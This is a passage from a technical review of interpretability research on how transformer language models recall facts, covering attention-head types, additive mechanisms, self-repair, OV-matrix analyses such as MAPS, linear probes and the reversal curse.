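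Similarly, the summed output of the MLP layers at the last position raises the scores of many attributes that fit the relation, without favouring the right one. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the top tokens are "Niger", "Burk" (the start of "Burkina Faso") and "Georgia", and the right answer is often quite far down such lists. The MLP layers cover a wider range of attributes than any one head. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that these layers respond either to what the relation heads have written or to the relation itself. For some relations, the MLP layers also have an indirect effect that depends on the subject, but the researchers do not explain this effect.

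### Mixed heads

A mixed head reads from both places. One example is L22H15, whose categories are sports and communication. The table shows how the two parts combine in its DLA for two tokens on the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

| Token | From the relation | From the subject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "games" | 1.082 | about 0.27 | 1.354 |
| "basketball" | 1.026 | 0.397 | 1.427 |

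The 0.27 for "games" is its total minus its relation part. With only the relation's tokens, "games" would lead by 0.056. The subject's tokens add more to "basketball" than to any other token, enough to put it ahead by 0.073 in total. If this head worked alone, that lead would make "basketball" only about 8 per cent more likely than "games" after softmax.

Other mixed heads do better or worse depending on how well their categories fit the prompt. On the same prompt, L17H30 puts "players" first and "basketball" thirty-fifth, because it seems to specialise in players and things that people play. L23H22, which specialises in countries and languages, puts "Italy" first for the Colosseum, with 0.960 from the subject and 0.304 from the relation. L26H8 gives "Rome" and "Italy" for the Colosseum but "Paris" for the Taj Mahal, though its scores there are only about 0.2.

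L26H8 also shows that the boundary around mixed heads is fuzzy. For the Colosseum, its subject part for "Italy" is about nine times its relation part, and for the Eiffel Tower, its subject part for "France" is about 21 times its relation part. It counts as mixed but behaves much like a subject head. Chughtai and colleagues admit that the cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and they defend the distinction between subject heads and relation heads more firmly than the boundary around mixed heads. In their plot for the sport relation, the subject and relation heads separate cleanly.

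### What makes a mechanism additive

Chughtai and colleagues say that a model produces an output additively if three conditions hold:

1. Several components each independently add to the right answer's score.
2. These components differ in kind, so that they raise meaningfully different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions reinforce one another on the right answer, even if some of the components would put a different token first on their own.

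They illustrate this with a model that has to decide whether a whole number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise a list of such numbers, which would not be additive. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and another could add 1 if it is divisible by 3, while a constant bias gives "false" a score of 1.5. For 12, "true" gets 2 and wins. For 8, "true" gets only 1 and loses, and for 7 it gets nothing. Neither circuit can do the task alone, and neither one knows about the other. (The paper gives the bias as −1.5 for "false", but then "true" would win for every number.)

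The second condition rules out a model that just has two copies of the same circuit. Adding a duplicate would make the model more confident without giving it any new evidence.

In the Colosseum prompt, subject heads raise the scores of "Italy", "Rome" and other attributes of the building, while relation heads and MLP layers raise the scores of many countries. "Italy" is in both groups, so its score rises the most. The model's final ranking is consistent with this account: "Italy" is first, "Albania" second, "Rome" third, "Egypt" fourteenth and "ancient" thirty-fourth. When the prompt asks what sport Tom Brady plays, "football" is first, "golf" third, "baseball" fourth and "quarterback" fifth.

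"Rome" and "quarterback" are weaker evidence than they look, because both are closely related to the right answer and anything that raises the answer could raise them too. Stronger evidence comes from the prompt "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", where "CBE", a British honour he held, ranks thirty-first. Since CBE is not a university, a mechanism that extracted only the requested fact would not be expected to raise it.

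Chughtai and colleagues offer two speculative reasons why training would produce this arrangement. First, adding up several shallow circuits takes fewer consecutive steps than working out the relation and then using it to query the subject. Second, softmax exponentiates the scores, so slightly raising the scores of many wrong answers does little harm if the right answer ends up well ahead.

### Shares of the score

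Of the ten heads with the highest DLA for each prompt, 37 per cent were subject heads, 33 per cent relation heads and 30 per cent mixed heads. The mix varies with the relation. For sports, the top ten contained two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while for countries it contained four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads.

Across the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent.

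These shares leave out several components that lowered the right answer's score, so they don't describe the final score exactly. For example, if the components that raise the score add 20 in total and the suppressing ones subtract 5, subject heads with 18 per cent of the 20 supply 3.6, which is 24 per cent of the final score of 15. The comparison between the four groups still holds if the omitted components don't belong mainly to one of them. That may not be the case, because McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often reduce the score of the leading token. Omitting suppressing components may therefore make the MLP layers look more helpful than they are.

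The shares also depend on the prompts. The researchers used only 106 (the paper's counts for the ten relations add up to 93), because the model had to be able to recall each fact and the answer had to be unambiguous. This left mostly categorical facts about sports, countries, cities and the like. The researchers also excluded facts that the model could get by copying, such as the city of the Sydney Opera House.

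All ten relation texts name the category of the answer, as in "plays the *sport* of" or "is a product by the *company* of", which gives relation heads an obvious word to read. A CounterFact prompt like "Beats Music is owned by" has no such word, so relation heads may contribute less there. The prompts were enough for Chughtai and colleagues to show that the different kinds of head exist, which was their aim. They say they did not try to measure how important each mechanism is in general.

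### Self-repair

A high direct logit attribution (DLA) suggests that a head matters. Removing the head and checking whether the model gets worse can test this, but in factual recall the test can fail because later parts of the model compensate for the missing head. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts from CounterFact. For each layer, they measured the layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top answer (DLA for a whole layer) and the drop in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller.

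They then measured every layer's direct effect again after the removal. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLP layers, which had lowered the top answer's score in the intact model, also lowered it less because there was less of it to lower. At middle layers, where these effects are strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

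This happened in a model trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused it, because dropout would favor models with backup components. McGrath and colleagues could only guess at another explanation.

Their experiments removed whole attention layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several models, including members of the Pythia suite, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the right token's score and the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied a lot from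 token to token. Sometimes the score even rose when they removed a head that had been raising it.

Some of this compensation comes from the normalisation rather than from another head or MLP layer. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, to which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes everything else grow by 2 per cent. The score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. DLA leaves it out because it holds σ fixed.

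### Removing only the direct path

Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct contribution of a group of heads to the final scores and let every later component receive its usual input. This prevented self-repair, because later components had nothing to compensate for. The table shows how much the model's loss rose for two contrasting relations. A higher loss means the model gave less probability to the right answer.

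| What they removed | "plays the sport of" | "has the primary macronutrient of" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline loss) | 0.68 | 1.60 |
| Subject heads | +17% | +191% |
| Relation heads | +254% | +11% |
| Mixed heads | +346% | +69% |
| MLP layers | +483% | +189% |

If the loss is the usual negative natural logarithm of the probability, these percentages can be converted into probabilities. The model typically gives the right sport a probability of about 51 per cent. This falls to about 45 per cent without the direct contribution of the subject heads, and to 2 per cent without that of the MLP layers. For macronutrients, the probability falls from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent without the subject heads, but only to 17 per cent without the relation heads.

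The MLP layers matter so much for sports because they raise the scores of all sports together, even though they don't raise the right sport above the others. The right answer has to outscore about 50,000 other tokens, most of which are not sports, so raising every sport puts it ahead of most of them.

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that removing any of the four groups significantly harms performance in every case, though "significantly" is a strong word for the changes of 11 and 17 per cent. The more interesting result is how much the balance among the groups differs between relations. The overall shares of 18, 24, 27 and 30 per cent are averages, so they don't show these differences.

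This experiment is also less independent of DLA than an ordinary ablation would be, because it deletes terms from the sum that DLA had already measured and then converts the result into a loss. It confirms that the contributions are large enough to affect the prediction, but it doesn't measure how well the model would perform if the heads were removed. Self-repair suggests that the model would often perform better than the table implies.

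### When later layers undo earlier ones

DLA can also mislead in an unmodified model. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads have written. They suggest that this removal serves to free up space in the residual stream. If an early head adds 2 to the score of "Italy" and a later head removes it, DLA still credits the early head with the full 2, even though that contribution doesn't reach the output.

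Larger models show a related pattern. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2, meaning that each layer partly reversed what the previous one added. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

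This seems to conflict with the first condition for additivity, that components contribute independently. The problem may be smaller for the heads discussed here, though, because the corrections are strongest in the first two thirds of a model's layers, and several of the important heads in Pythia-2.8b, such as L22H15 and L23H22, come later. Patrawala and colleagues did not test Pythia. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where Chughtai and colleagues also found all three kinds of head.

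### Subject information in the relation's tokens

In the example of L22H15, the relation part ranked "basketball" second, behind "games" and ahead of every other sport. The words "plays the sport of" alone should not favour basketball over other sports, but an earlier layer may have moved information about basketball from Michael Jordan's name to the relation's tokens.

To test for this leak, Chughtai and colleagues blocked all of the relation's tokens except the last from attending to the subject. In the relation part of six mixed heads, with three prompts for each head, the right answer fell by an average of 167 places in the ranking. They take this as a sign of significant leakage.

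Nearly all of that average comes from one case, L26H8 on the Taj Mahal prompt, where the head writes "Paris". The right answer ranked about 22,600th to begin with and about 25,500th afterwards, and both ranks are so low that the change means very little. Without this case, the average fall is 9 places, and the median over all 18 cases is 2. The right answer fell in eleven cases, stayed in the same place in four and rose in three.

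The individual cases are more informative than the average. For Tom Brady, "football" dropped from first to tenth place in the relation part of L22H15, so the relation's tokens had been supplying some information about him. For Michael Jordan, "basketball" rose from second to first, so leaked information about him does not explain why L22H15 favoured basketball in that prompt. The head may write "basketball" strongly whenever it attends to tokens about sport.

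The test could also have missed some leakage, because the last token of the prompt counts as part of the relation and kept its access to the subject. Any subject information that reached this token in a lower layer would still show up in the relation part.

The clearest case is head L26H6 in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. It attends only to the relation's tokens but raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, L26H6 raised the scores of the same set of sports for every player. They suggest that another head, at the token "sport", extracts the player's sport from his name, and L26H6 then moves it to the end of the prompt along with a general list of sports.

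If that is right, the player-specific part of L26H6's work is closer to carrying information than selecting it, because an earlier head has already singled out the sport. The term "relation head" would describe the position L26H6 reads from but not the information it reads there. Chughtai and colleagues infer that larger models may use more sophisticated circuits and that the set of mechanisms they identified may not be universal.

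### Does the relation steer the heads?

In the three-step account, the relation steers the upper heads, which it can do only by changing how strongly they attend to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that clearly work this way, all of which dealt with facts about countries. One of them, L17H2, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. The remaining subject heads either attended to the subject regardless of the relation or varied in ways the researchers could not interpret.

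However, the attention patterns they describe come only from several subject heads, on prompts about Michael Jordan with different relations. Relation-dependent attention could be more common with other subjects or in heads they did not examine.

If it really is rare for one head to combine the subject with the relation, the model selects the answer mostly by summing the outputs of its heads and MLP layers. Subject heads raise the scores of facts about the subject, while relation heads and MLP layers raise the scores of answers of the right type. The requested fact gets support from both, so the sum can favor it without any one head combining the two.

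Geva and colleagues' measurements are mostly compatible with this account. An extraction event depends on a whole layer's update, so a subject head and a relation head in the same layer could produce one together even if neither would alone. The two parts of a mixed head could do the same. Blocking attention to the relation's tokens would hurt the prediction on either account, since it would also cut off what relation heads write directly.

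Chughtai and colleagues list detailed categories for nine heads. The three relation heads are in layers 13, 14 and 18, the three subject heads in layers 17, 17 and 21, and the three mixed heads in layers 22, 23 and 26. This is a small sample, but it also fits the earlier finding in GPT-2 and GPT-J that the relation reaches the last position before the subject does. The additive account differs in how it explains this order. An early relation head can raise the scores of a list of countries without any later head using the relation to decide what to read.

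### Attention head superposition

Chughtai and colleagues found subject heads and relation heads while looking for a real example of attention head superposition, in which a model performs more tasks than it has heads by spreading each task over several heads. They hoped to find one in factual recall. Interpretability researchers already knew that single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, which suggests that a neuron is the wrong unit to study, and the same might be true of a head.

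In a hypothetical example, two heads, X and Y, have to produce three different outputs, A, B and C, in three contexts. X writes A + 2B − 2C when it is active, and Y writes A − 2B + 2C when it is active.

| Context | Active heads | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2A | A |
| B | X | A + 2B − 2C | B |
| C | Y | A − 2B + 2C | C |

In context A, direct logit attribution (DLA) would show head X raising B's score twice as much as A's, and head Y raising C's score twice as much as A's. Both descriptions would be accurate, but neither would show that the two heads together produce A because their effects on B and C cancel.

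The scheme needs the context to switch heads on and off. In a factual prompt, the relation would have to do this by changing how strongly each head attends to the subject, and Chughtai and colleagues found that it changes this attention too little for the scheme to work. Factual recall had looked like a good place to search for the scheme because a model probably knows many more kinds of facts than it has heads.

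The evidence from small models is also unsettled. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the idea with a toy model meant to demonstrate it in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of preliminary research notes. According to *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up project by other researchers, the team later looked at a simpler model with two heads and found a different underlying algorithm. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report that they have since made the problem a priority and tried several approaches, but ask readers to treat these results as preliminary as well.

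## Evidence from the value and output matrices

Splitting the answer's score by head shows what each head wrote for about a hundred chosen prompts. A head's value and output matrices are the same for every prompt, so researchers can also multiply them out to see what the head would write for any token in the vocabulary. If heads store facts, these products should contain them.

### Reading a head without running the model

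Take the embedding of one token, multiply it by W_V and W_O, and multiply the result by the output matrix. This gives the score that the head would add to every token in the vocabulary if it put all its attention on that one token and read only its embedding. Doing this for the whole vocabulary at once gives a square matrix,

G = E W_V W_O U

where E is the embedding matrix, with a row for each token, and U is the output matrix, with a column for each token. The entry G(s, a) is what the head adds to the score of token a when it reads token s. If the subject's vector in the four-dimensional example were the embedding of "Colosseum", the entry for "Colosseum" and "Italy" would be 3, which the attention weight of 0.6 then reduces to 1.8.

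Geva and colleagues took this method from *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* by Dar and colleagues (2022). They write the product as E^T W_VO E, where E is the embedding matrix, although the shape they give for E requires the transpose on the right instead. Using E twice makes no difference in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. For models with separate matrices, Elhelo and Geva put the unembedding matrix U on the right, because Elhage and colleagues had suggested that this is more faithful.

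In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, G has 50,257 rows and as many columns, or about 2.5 billion entries, but the head that produces it has only 204,800 parameters in W_V and W_O. G's rank is at most 64, so its rows can't vary independently. Tokens with similar embeddings get similar rows. When the right answer is near the top of a token's row, the head may hold a fact about that token, or it may apply a general rule that also covers tokens with similar embeddings.

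### Matching subjects to answers

An extraction event is a layer whose attention update has the right answer as its top token. For each event, Geva and colleagues looked up the row of G for each of the subject's tokens and counted a match if the answer was among the ten highest entries in any of these rows. They found a head with a match for 30.2 per cent of the events in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. The matches in GPT-2 came from 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The table shows three of them.

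| Head in GPT-2 | Subject | Matching token | Some of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 33, head 13 | Barry Zito | "ito" | "Baseball", "MLB", "Bethesda", "pitcher" |
| Layer 37, head 3 | iPod Classic | "iPod" | "Macintosh", "Apple", "MacBook", "Beck" |
| Layer 44, head 16 | Philippus van Limborch | "van" | "Dutch", "Netherlands", "Amsterdam", "Vanessa" |

The link from "iPod" to "Apple" looks like a stored fact. The link from "van" to "Amsterdam" is a reasonable guess about a Dutch person rather than a fact about Limborch, because this head would favour "Amsterdam" for anyone with "van" in their name. Saynova and colleagues found similar name-based shortcuts among the same GPT-2 queries.

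Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10 per cent of the queries. Geva and colleagues listed the largest entries in these heads' G matrices and found hundreds of factual associations, so they call the heads "knowledge hubs". Head 25 of layer 43 links "Minneapolis" to "Minnesota" and "Blackhawks" to "Chicago". Head 20 of layer 36 links "Korean" to "Seoul" and "Hawai" to "Honolulu", but also "Vietnamese" to "Thai". Head 9 of layer 31 works mostly on pieces of names, linking "oglu" to "Turkish", "Hiro" to "Japanese", and "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". The entries for "Sven" reflect the usual nationalities of people with that name, which can help in guessing a person's nationality without identifying which Sven is meant.

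Elhelo and Geva point out that a list of the largest entries favours tokens with long embedding vectors and may come from only a few rows. They prefer to start with the tokens whose embedding vectors the head's matrices stretch by the largest factor. In GPT-2, the two methods pick out almost entirely different pairs. The hub lists therefore show that these heads contain factual links, but not that such links are typical of what the heads do.

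### How many matches would chance produce?

Geva and colleagues don't report how many matches they would expect by chance, which depends on which heads they searched. GPT-2 has 25 heads in each of its 48 layers. If they searched only the layer where the extraction event happened, the top ten tokens of its 25 heads would cover at most 250 of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, or 0.5 per cent, for each subject token. The 30.2 per cent match rate would then be far above chance. If they searched all 1,200 heads, the lists could cover up to 12,000 tokens, or 24 per cent. A match for any of the subject's tokens counts, so the limit for a three-token name would be 72 per cent, and a match rate of 30.2 per cent would be weak evidence.

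The paper doesn't specify whether the search covered only the extraction event's layer or all layers. The first is the more natural reading, since an extraction event belongs to one layer. GPT-J has only 16 heads in each of its 28 layers, 448 in total, so under either procedure random lists would produce fewer matches than in GPT-2, but GPT-J had more.

Even so, the comparison with random lists overstates the evidence that the heads store facts. Many of the answers are common words such as "French" or "London", and a head that ranks "French" highly for thousands of different tokens would match many French subjects without storing any facts about them. A better control would pair each subject with another subject's answer and count the matches that remain.

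Another problem is that heads in layers 24 to 45 don't read bare embeddings. The embedding is still one of the terms in the vector they read, so a row of G gives the part of the head's output that comes from that term (up to scaling), but by layer 30 the MLP layers may have added much larger terms. Also, most of the subject's information reaches the end of the prompt from the subject's last token, and the matching token is often an earlier one, such as "iPod" or "van". A head that attends to "Classic" receives only the information from "iPod" that earlier attention layers copied there, in whatever form they copied it.

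### MAPS: scoring whole relations

A single match can be luck, but a head that gives the right capital for most countries is hard to explain that way. In 2024 Elhelo and Geva built a method on this idea and called it MAPS, for Mapping Attention head ParameterS. It works as follows:

1. Compute the head's version of G. In five of the six models they tested, they first passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer, except for heads in the first layer, which come before it. They skipped this step in Llama-3.1 70B, where the results were better without it.
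2. Collect pairs of tokens that express a relation, such as "France" and "Paris". They used 20 relations covering knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations such as copying a word.
3. Calculate the share of pairs for which the second token is among the top k in the first token's row. For most relations, k is 10 in the GPT-2, Phi-2 and Pythia models and 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies.
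4. Say that the head implements the relation if this share is at least 15 per cent.

For example, the Pythia models have 32 country and capital pairs in which both words are single tokens. A head must get at least five of them right to pass. The best head in Pythia 12B gets 31 right (97 per cent).

Elhelo and Geva checked whether heads could pass the threshold by chance by replacing each layer's OV matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread. In GPT-2, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the real heads. In the other five models, no random matrix passed. The 30.2 per cent figure lacks this kind of baseline. However, random matrices don't share the real heads' tendency to favour common words.

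They then tested whether the scores describe what the heads do when the model runs. They gave the model prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output at "England" onto the vocabulary to see whether "London" appeared among the top tokens. For country to capital in Pythia 12B, the correlation between this measure and the score from the weights was 0.93 when heads could attend only to the country itself, and 0.89 when they could attend normally. The correlations were much lower for some relations. For products and the companies that make them, they were 0.46 and 0.49 in Llama-3.1 8B, but no head in that model scored above 0.18 for this relation, so there was little to predict.

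A second test removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B, from the last position of prompts that required the relation. For comparison, it also removed the same number of other heads, chosen at random.

| Relation in Pythia 12B | Heads that pass | Best head's score | Accuracy before | Without top-scoring heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
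| Country to capital | 31 | 97% | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Country to language | 30 | 86% | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| Object to category | 19 | 74% | 78% | 39% | 68% |

Removing the capital heads did not hurt accuracy on control tasks that used other relations (89 per cent before, 90 per cent after). In the Llama-3.1 models the drops were often smaller, though for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in either comparison. The large drops in Pythia are surprising because models can compensate well for losing one head. Removing dozens of heads with the same function probably leaves few backups.

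The weights show which heads a model needs for a relation, but it is less clear whether these heads *store* the relation's facts. When a head ranks "Paris" highly after reading little more than the embedding of "France", the link must come from the head, the first MLP layer or the embedding. It could come from the embedding, since Geva and colleagues found related words in the embeddings of subject tokens. "France" is also a very common word, so its embedding could easily contain a direction for Paris that the head only maps to the output.

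Names with several tokens have no row in G, so they provide some evidence. Elhelo and Geva repeated the comparison with running models for such names, using 11 relations and three models. In 53 of 64 combinations, the correlation was higher than for one-token names or within 0.05 of it. In the rest it fell by up to 0.13 but stayed at 0.63 or above. If heads had memorised a list of one-token countries, we wouldn't expect their scores to carry over to countries whose names the model has to assemble first. More likely, early layers give both kinds of country a similar form and the heads work on that form, which is closer to selecting than storing. This pattern across heads doesn't show, though, that any one head gets the right capital for a given multi-token country.

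Most heads in these models have other functions. For each head in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens it stretches the most and the five tokens it promotes for each of them, then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found one in 62 per cent of the heads. Of the 107 of these heads that the researchers examined, they classed 38 per cent as semantic, such as going from "day" to "month". Another 36 per cent performed simple operations such as capitalising a word, and 26 per cent were linguistic, such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition". In 80 per cent of cases, people who checked GPT-4o's work agreed with it about whether a pattern existed.

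The method finds only associations that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens. It doesn't show where a head attends, and it finds less in early layers, where the vectors may not yet use the output vocabulary's directions.

### Applying the matrices to real subject vectors

Researchers can avoid the problem with bare embeddings by running the model up to a given layer, taking the vector at the subject's last token, and multiplying it by the head's OV matrix and the output matrix. This treats the head as a probe, a simple linear map that reads a property from an internal vector. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, but this one comes from the model's weights.

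Chughtai and colleagues did this with subject heads, which attend mainly to the subject, in Pythia-2.8b. They kept only tokens that a head's output alone would give a probability above 1 per cent. The table shows some of the results. A dash means that no token they considered meaningful passed this threshold.

| Subject | L21H9 | L16H20 | L17H2 | L17H17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | "basketball", "shooting" | "basketball", "NBA" | "USA", "Chicago" | "Jordan", "Nile" |
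| Roger Federer | "tennis" | "singles", "ATP", "tennis" | "Switzerland", "global" | – |
| Stephen Hawking | – | – | "England", "London" | – |
| The Colosseum | "fight" | – | "Italy", "Rome" | "Italy", "Rome" |
| The Taj Mahal | – | – | "India" | "Indian", "Pakistani" |

L17H2 gives the right country for an athlete, a physicist and two buildings. The simplest explanation is that the vectors of these subjects already contain their countries in a common form, which the head translates into output tokens. The selecting head in the four-dimensional example worked this way.

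For Michael Jordan, L17H17 mistakenly gives "Jordan" and "Nile", so it seems to have responded to the name of a country or river rather than the basketball player. Some information about the token itself, apart from its context, must therefore survive to layer 17, where a head can still use it. G might describe the head quite well in cases like this.

These results come from eight subjects and a qualitative reading of the top tokens. They show that the heads can extract sensible attributes, but not how often they do.

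### Recalling the sports of 1,500 athletes

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested one of the same heads on a much larger sample while investigating how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. Each prompt began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf.

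To find the important heads, the researchers replaced each component's output with its output for an athlete from another sport. They let the replacement affect only the direct path to the final scores. A few components mattered, and the most important head was L16H20. It usually attends from the end of the prompt to the athlete's last name token.

They then built a probe from this head's OV matrix and the columns of the output matrix for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". They subtracted the average vector and applied the probe to the athlete's last name token. The probe gave the right sport for 98 per cent of the athletes. The full model scored 100 per cent, but only because the researchers had chosen athletes whose sport it already predicted correctly.

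L16H20 probably did not reach 98 per cent by memorising individual athletes. Everything it reads passes through 80 numbers. If the athletes' vectors were scattered at random in 80 dimensions, a linear rule could typically sort only about 160 of them into two arbitrary groups without error. L16H20 sorts 1,500 athletes into three groups with very few errors, so the vectors for players of the same sport must already have something in common.

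This common feature appears in the model's early layers. The same probe, taken from a head in layer 16, could already read the sport with about 90 per cent accuracy by layer 6. The attention heads in the first two layers bring the pieces of the name together at its last token, and later attention layers contribute little to finding the sport. When Google DeepMind's researchers gave the model only the name and replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards (counting from zero) with its average, the probe still reached up to 94 per cent accuracy, or 85 per cent if they stopped at layer 6.

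When Geva and colleagues fed early subject vectors to later heads, the vectors may have failed only because they didn't yet identify the subject. In the athlete experiments, the vector after the first two layers must already identify most of the athletes, because later MLP layers can find their sports from that position alone. But a linear map could not read the sport well from this vector. The link between athlete and sport therefore seems to be mostly in the early MLP layers, and L16H20 selects the sport after they have added it. However, the vector might identify the athlete in a form that L16H20 can't use until later layers have changed it.

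L16H20 also helps other heads. It attends from the athlete's last name token to that same token and writes the sport there, in the form that the output matrix reads. Much of the effect of the next five most important heads comes from reading what L16H20 wrote. One of them is L21H9, which also appears in the table of probes. When L21H9 produces "basketball" for Michael Jordan, it may be partly passing on the sport that L16H20 had already selected. A probe built from L21H9 can't distinguish this from L21H9 selecting the sport itself, because it would perform just as well in either case.

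This evidence covers one attribute, an athlete's sport, with three common values. Thousands of athletes can share a direction for basketball, but no large group of subjects shares a fact such as a date of birth. The same kind of head might still extract a date one component at a time, or the model might recall it in some other way.

### Linear decoding and parts of heads

The probes fit a broader finding. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) showed that a linear map can decode facts from an enriched subject vector. Such a map shows that the vector contains the attribute, but the model may not use that map. The model does use its OV matrices, which Chughtai and colleagues describe as linear decoding maps found "in the wild" because they are already part of the model and act on its predictions.

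A linear map may still be imprecise for closely related attributes. For the Eiffel Tower, L17H2 gives "Paris", "France" and "London" together. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that the model stores correlated attributes in overlapping directions, and they doubt that a linear method could separate them. The model may separate them by adding contributions from other components, such as relation heads that favour countries over cities.

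A whole head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. L21H9 promotes sports, violence and luxuries, which could be separate functions that share one pair of matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the weight matrices into simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any given input. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. During training, they search for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would change the output most, and penalise the decomposition for that change.

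This test is stricter than asking whether a head's top tokens look sensible to a person. Applied to a model with good factual recall, it could show whether a head like L21H9 has one piece for each category of attribute, which would suggest that it selects information, or one for each of many individual subjects, which would suggest that it stores information.

### One-way maps and the reversal curse

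An OV matrix turns subjects into attributes, but it doesn't automatically turn attributes back into subjects. Chughtai and colleagues argue that this may help explain why models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A, a failure that Berglund and colleagues (2023) named the reversal curse.

The argument starts with how a model recalls "A is B". Early layers enrich the vector at A, and a head then attends to A and extracts B. Training on this sentence strengthens both steps, but neither starts from B. Most modern models also use different matrices for embeddings and outputs, so A has one vector when the model reads it and another when the model predicts it. Finally, combining the tokens of a long name is a different task from producing them one at a time.

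A simplified calculation shows why a single OV matrix learns in one direction. Suppose that a head reads only embeddings, and write W for its OV matrix, e_A for the embedding of A and u_B for the output vector of B. The head's score for B after reading A is e_A W u_B. If W can change freely, one small training step that raises this score adds a multiple η of the outer product of e_A and u_B to W. The two directions then change by

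A to B: η (e_A · e_A)(u_B · u_B)

B to A: η (e_B · e_A)(u_B · u_A)

If all these vectors have length 1 and both dot products in the second line are 0.1, the score for B given A rises by η, while the score for A given B rises by only 0.01η. The argument holds even for a model like GPT-2 that uses the same matrix for embeddings and outputs.

A head can still learn both directions if the training text contains both. The knowledge hub in layer 43 of GPT-2 links "Chicago" to "Illinois" and "Illinois" to "Chicago". These are two different entries in G, and the training text presumably contained plenty of examples of each.

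Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation "indirect and suggestive". They studied an already trained model and did not train one on new facts stated in only one direction to see which weights changed. The explanation also doesn't require attention heads to store anything. If the early MLP layers store the link from A to B and the heads only select B, training on "A is B" would still leave the link from B to A unlearned.

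## Evidence from prompts that contradict what the model knows

A head's matrices show which answers it can write, but not what happens when the prompt suggests a different answer. To find out, several research groups have put a false statement in the prompt, as in "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Apple", which it learned in training, or repeat "Google" from the prompt.

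The remembered answer and the copied answer are different tokens, so the researchers can score each head by which one it favours:

D(h) = DLA(h, "Google") − DLA(h, "Apple")

DLA is the amount the head adds directly to a token's score. A head favours the copied answer when D is positive and the remembered one when D is negative.

The subtraction cancels whatever a head adds to both answers. A relation head that raises every company name by 1 gets a D of 0, even though it may help a lot in an ordinary prompt. A negative D also doesn't prove that a head supplies the fact. A head that supplies it by raising "Apple" by 2 gets a D of −2, but so does a head that only lowers "Google" by 2.

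### Memory heads and in-context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, wrote prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask what the capital of Poland is. They paired every country with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts, and checked whether the model's reply contained the real capital or the false one.

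Pythia models gave the real capital more often for countries that appear often in the Pile, the models' training set of 210 million documents. They repeated a false capital less often if its name was common in the Pile, like Beijing, than if it was rare, like Palikir. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the real capital more often.

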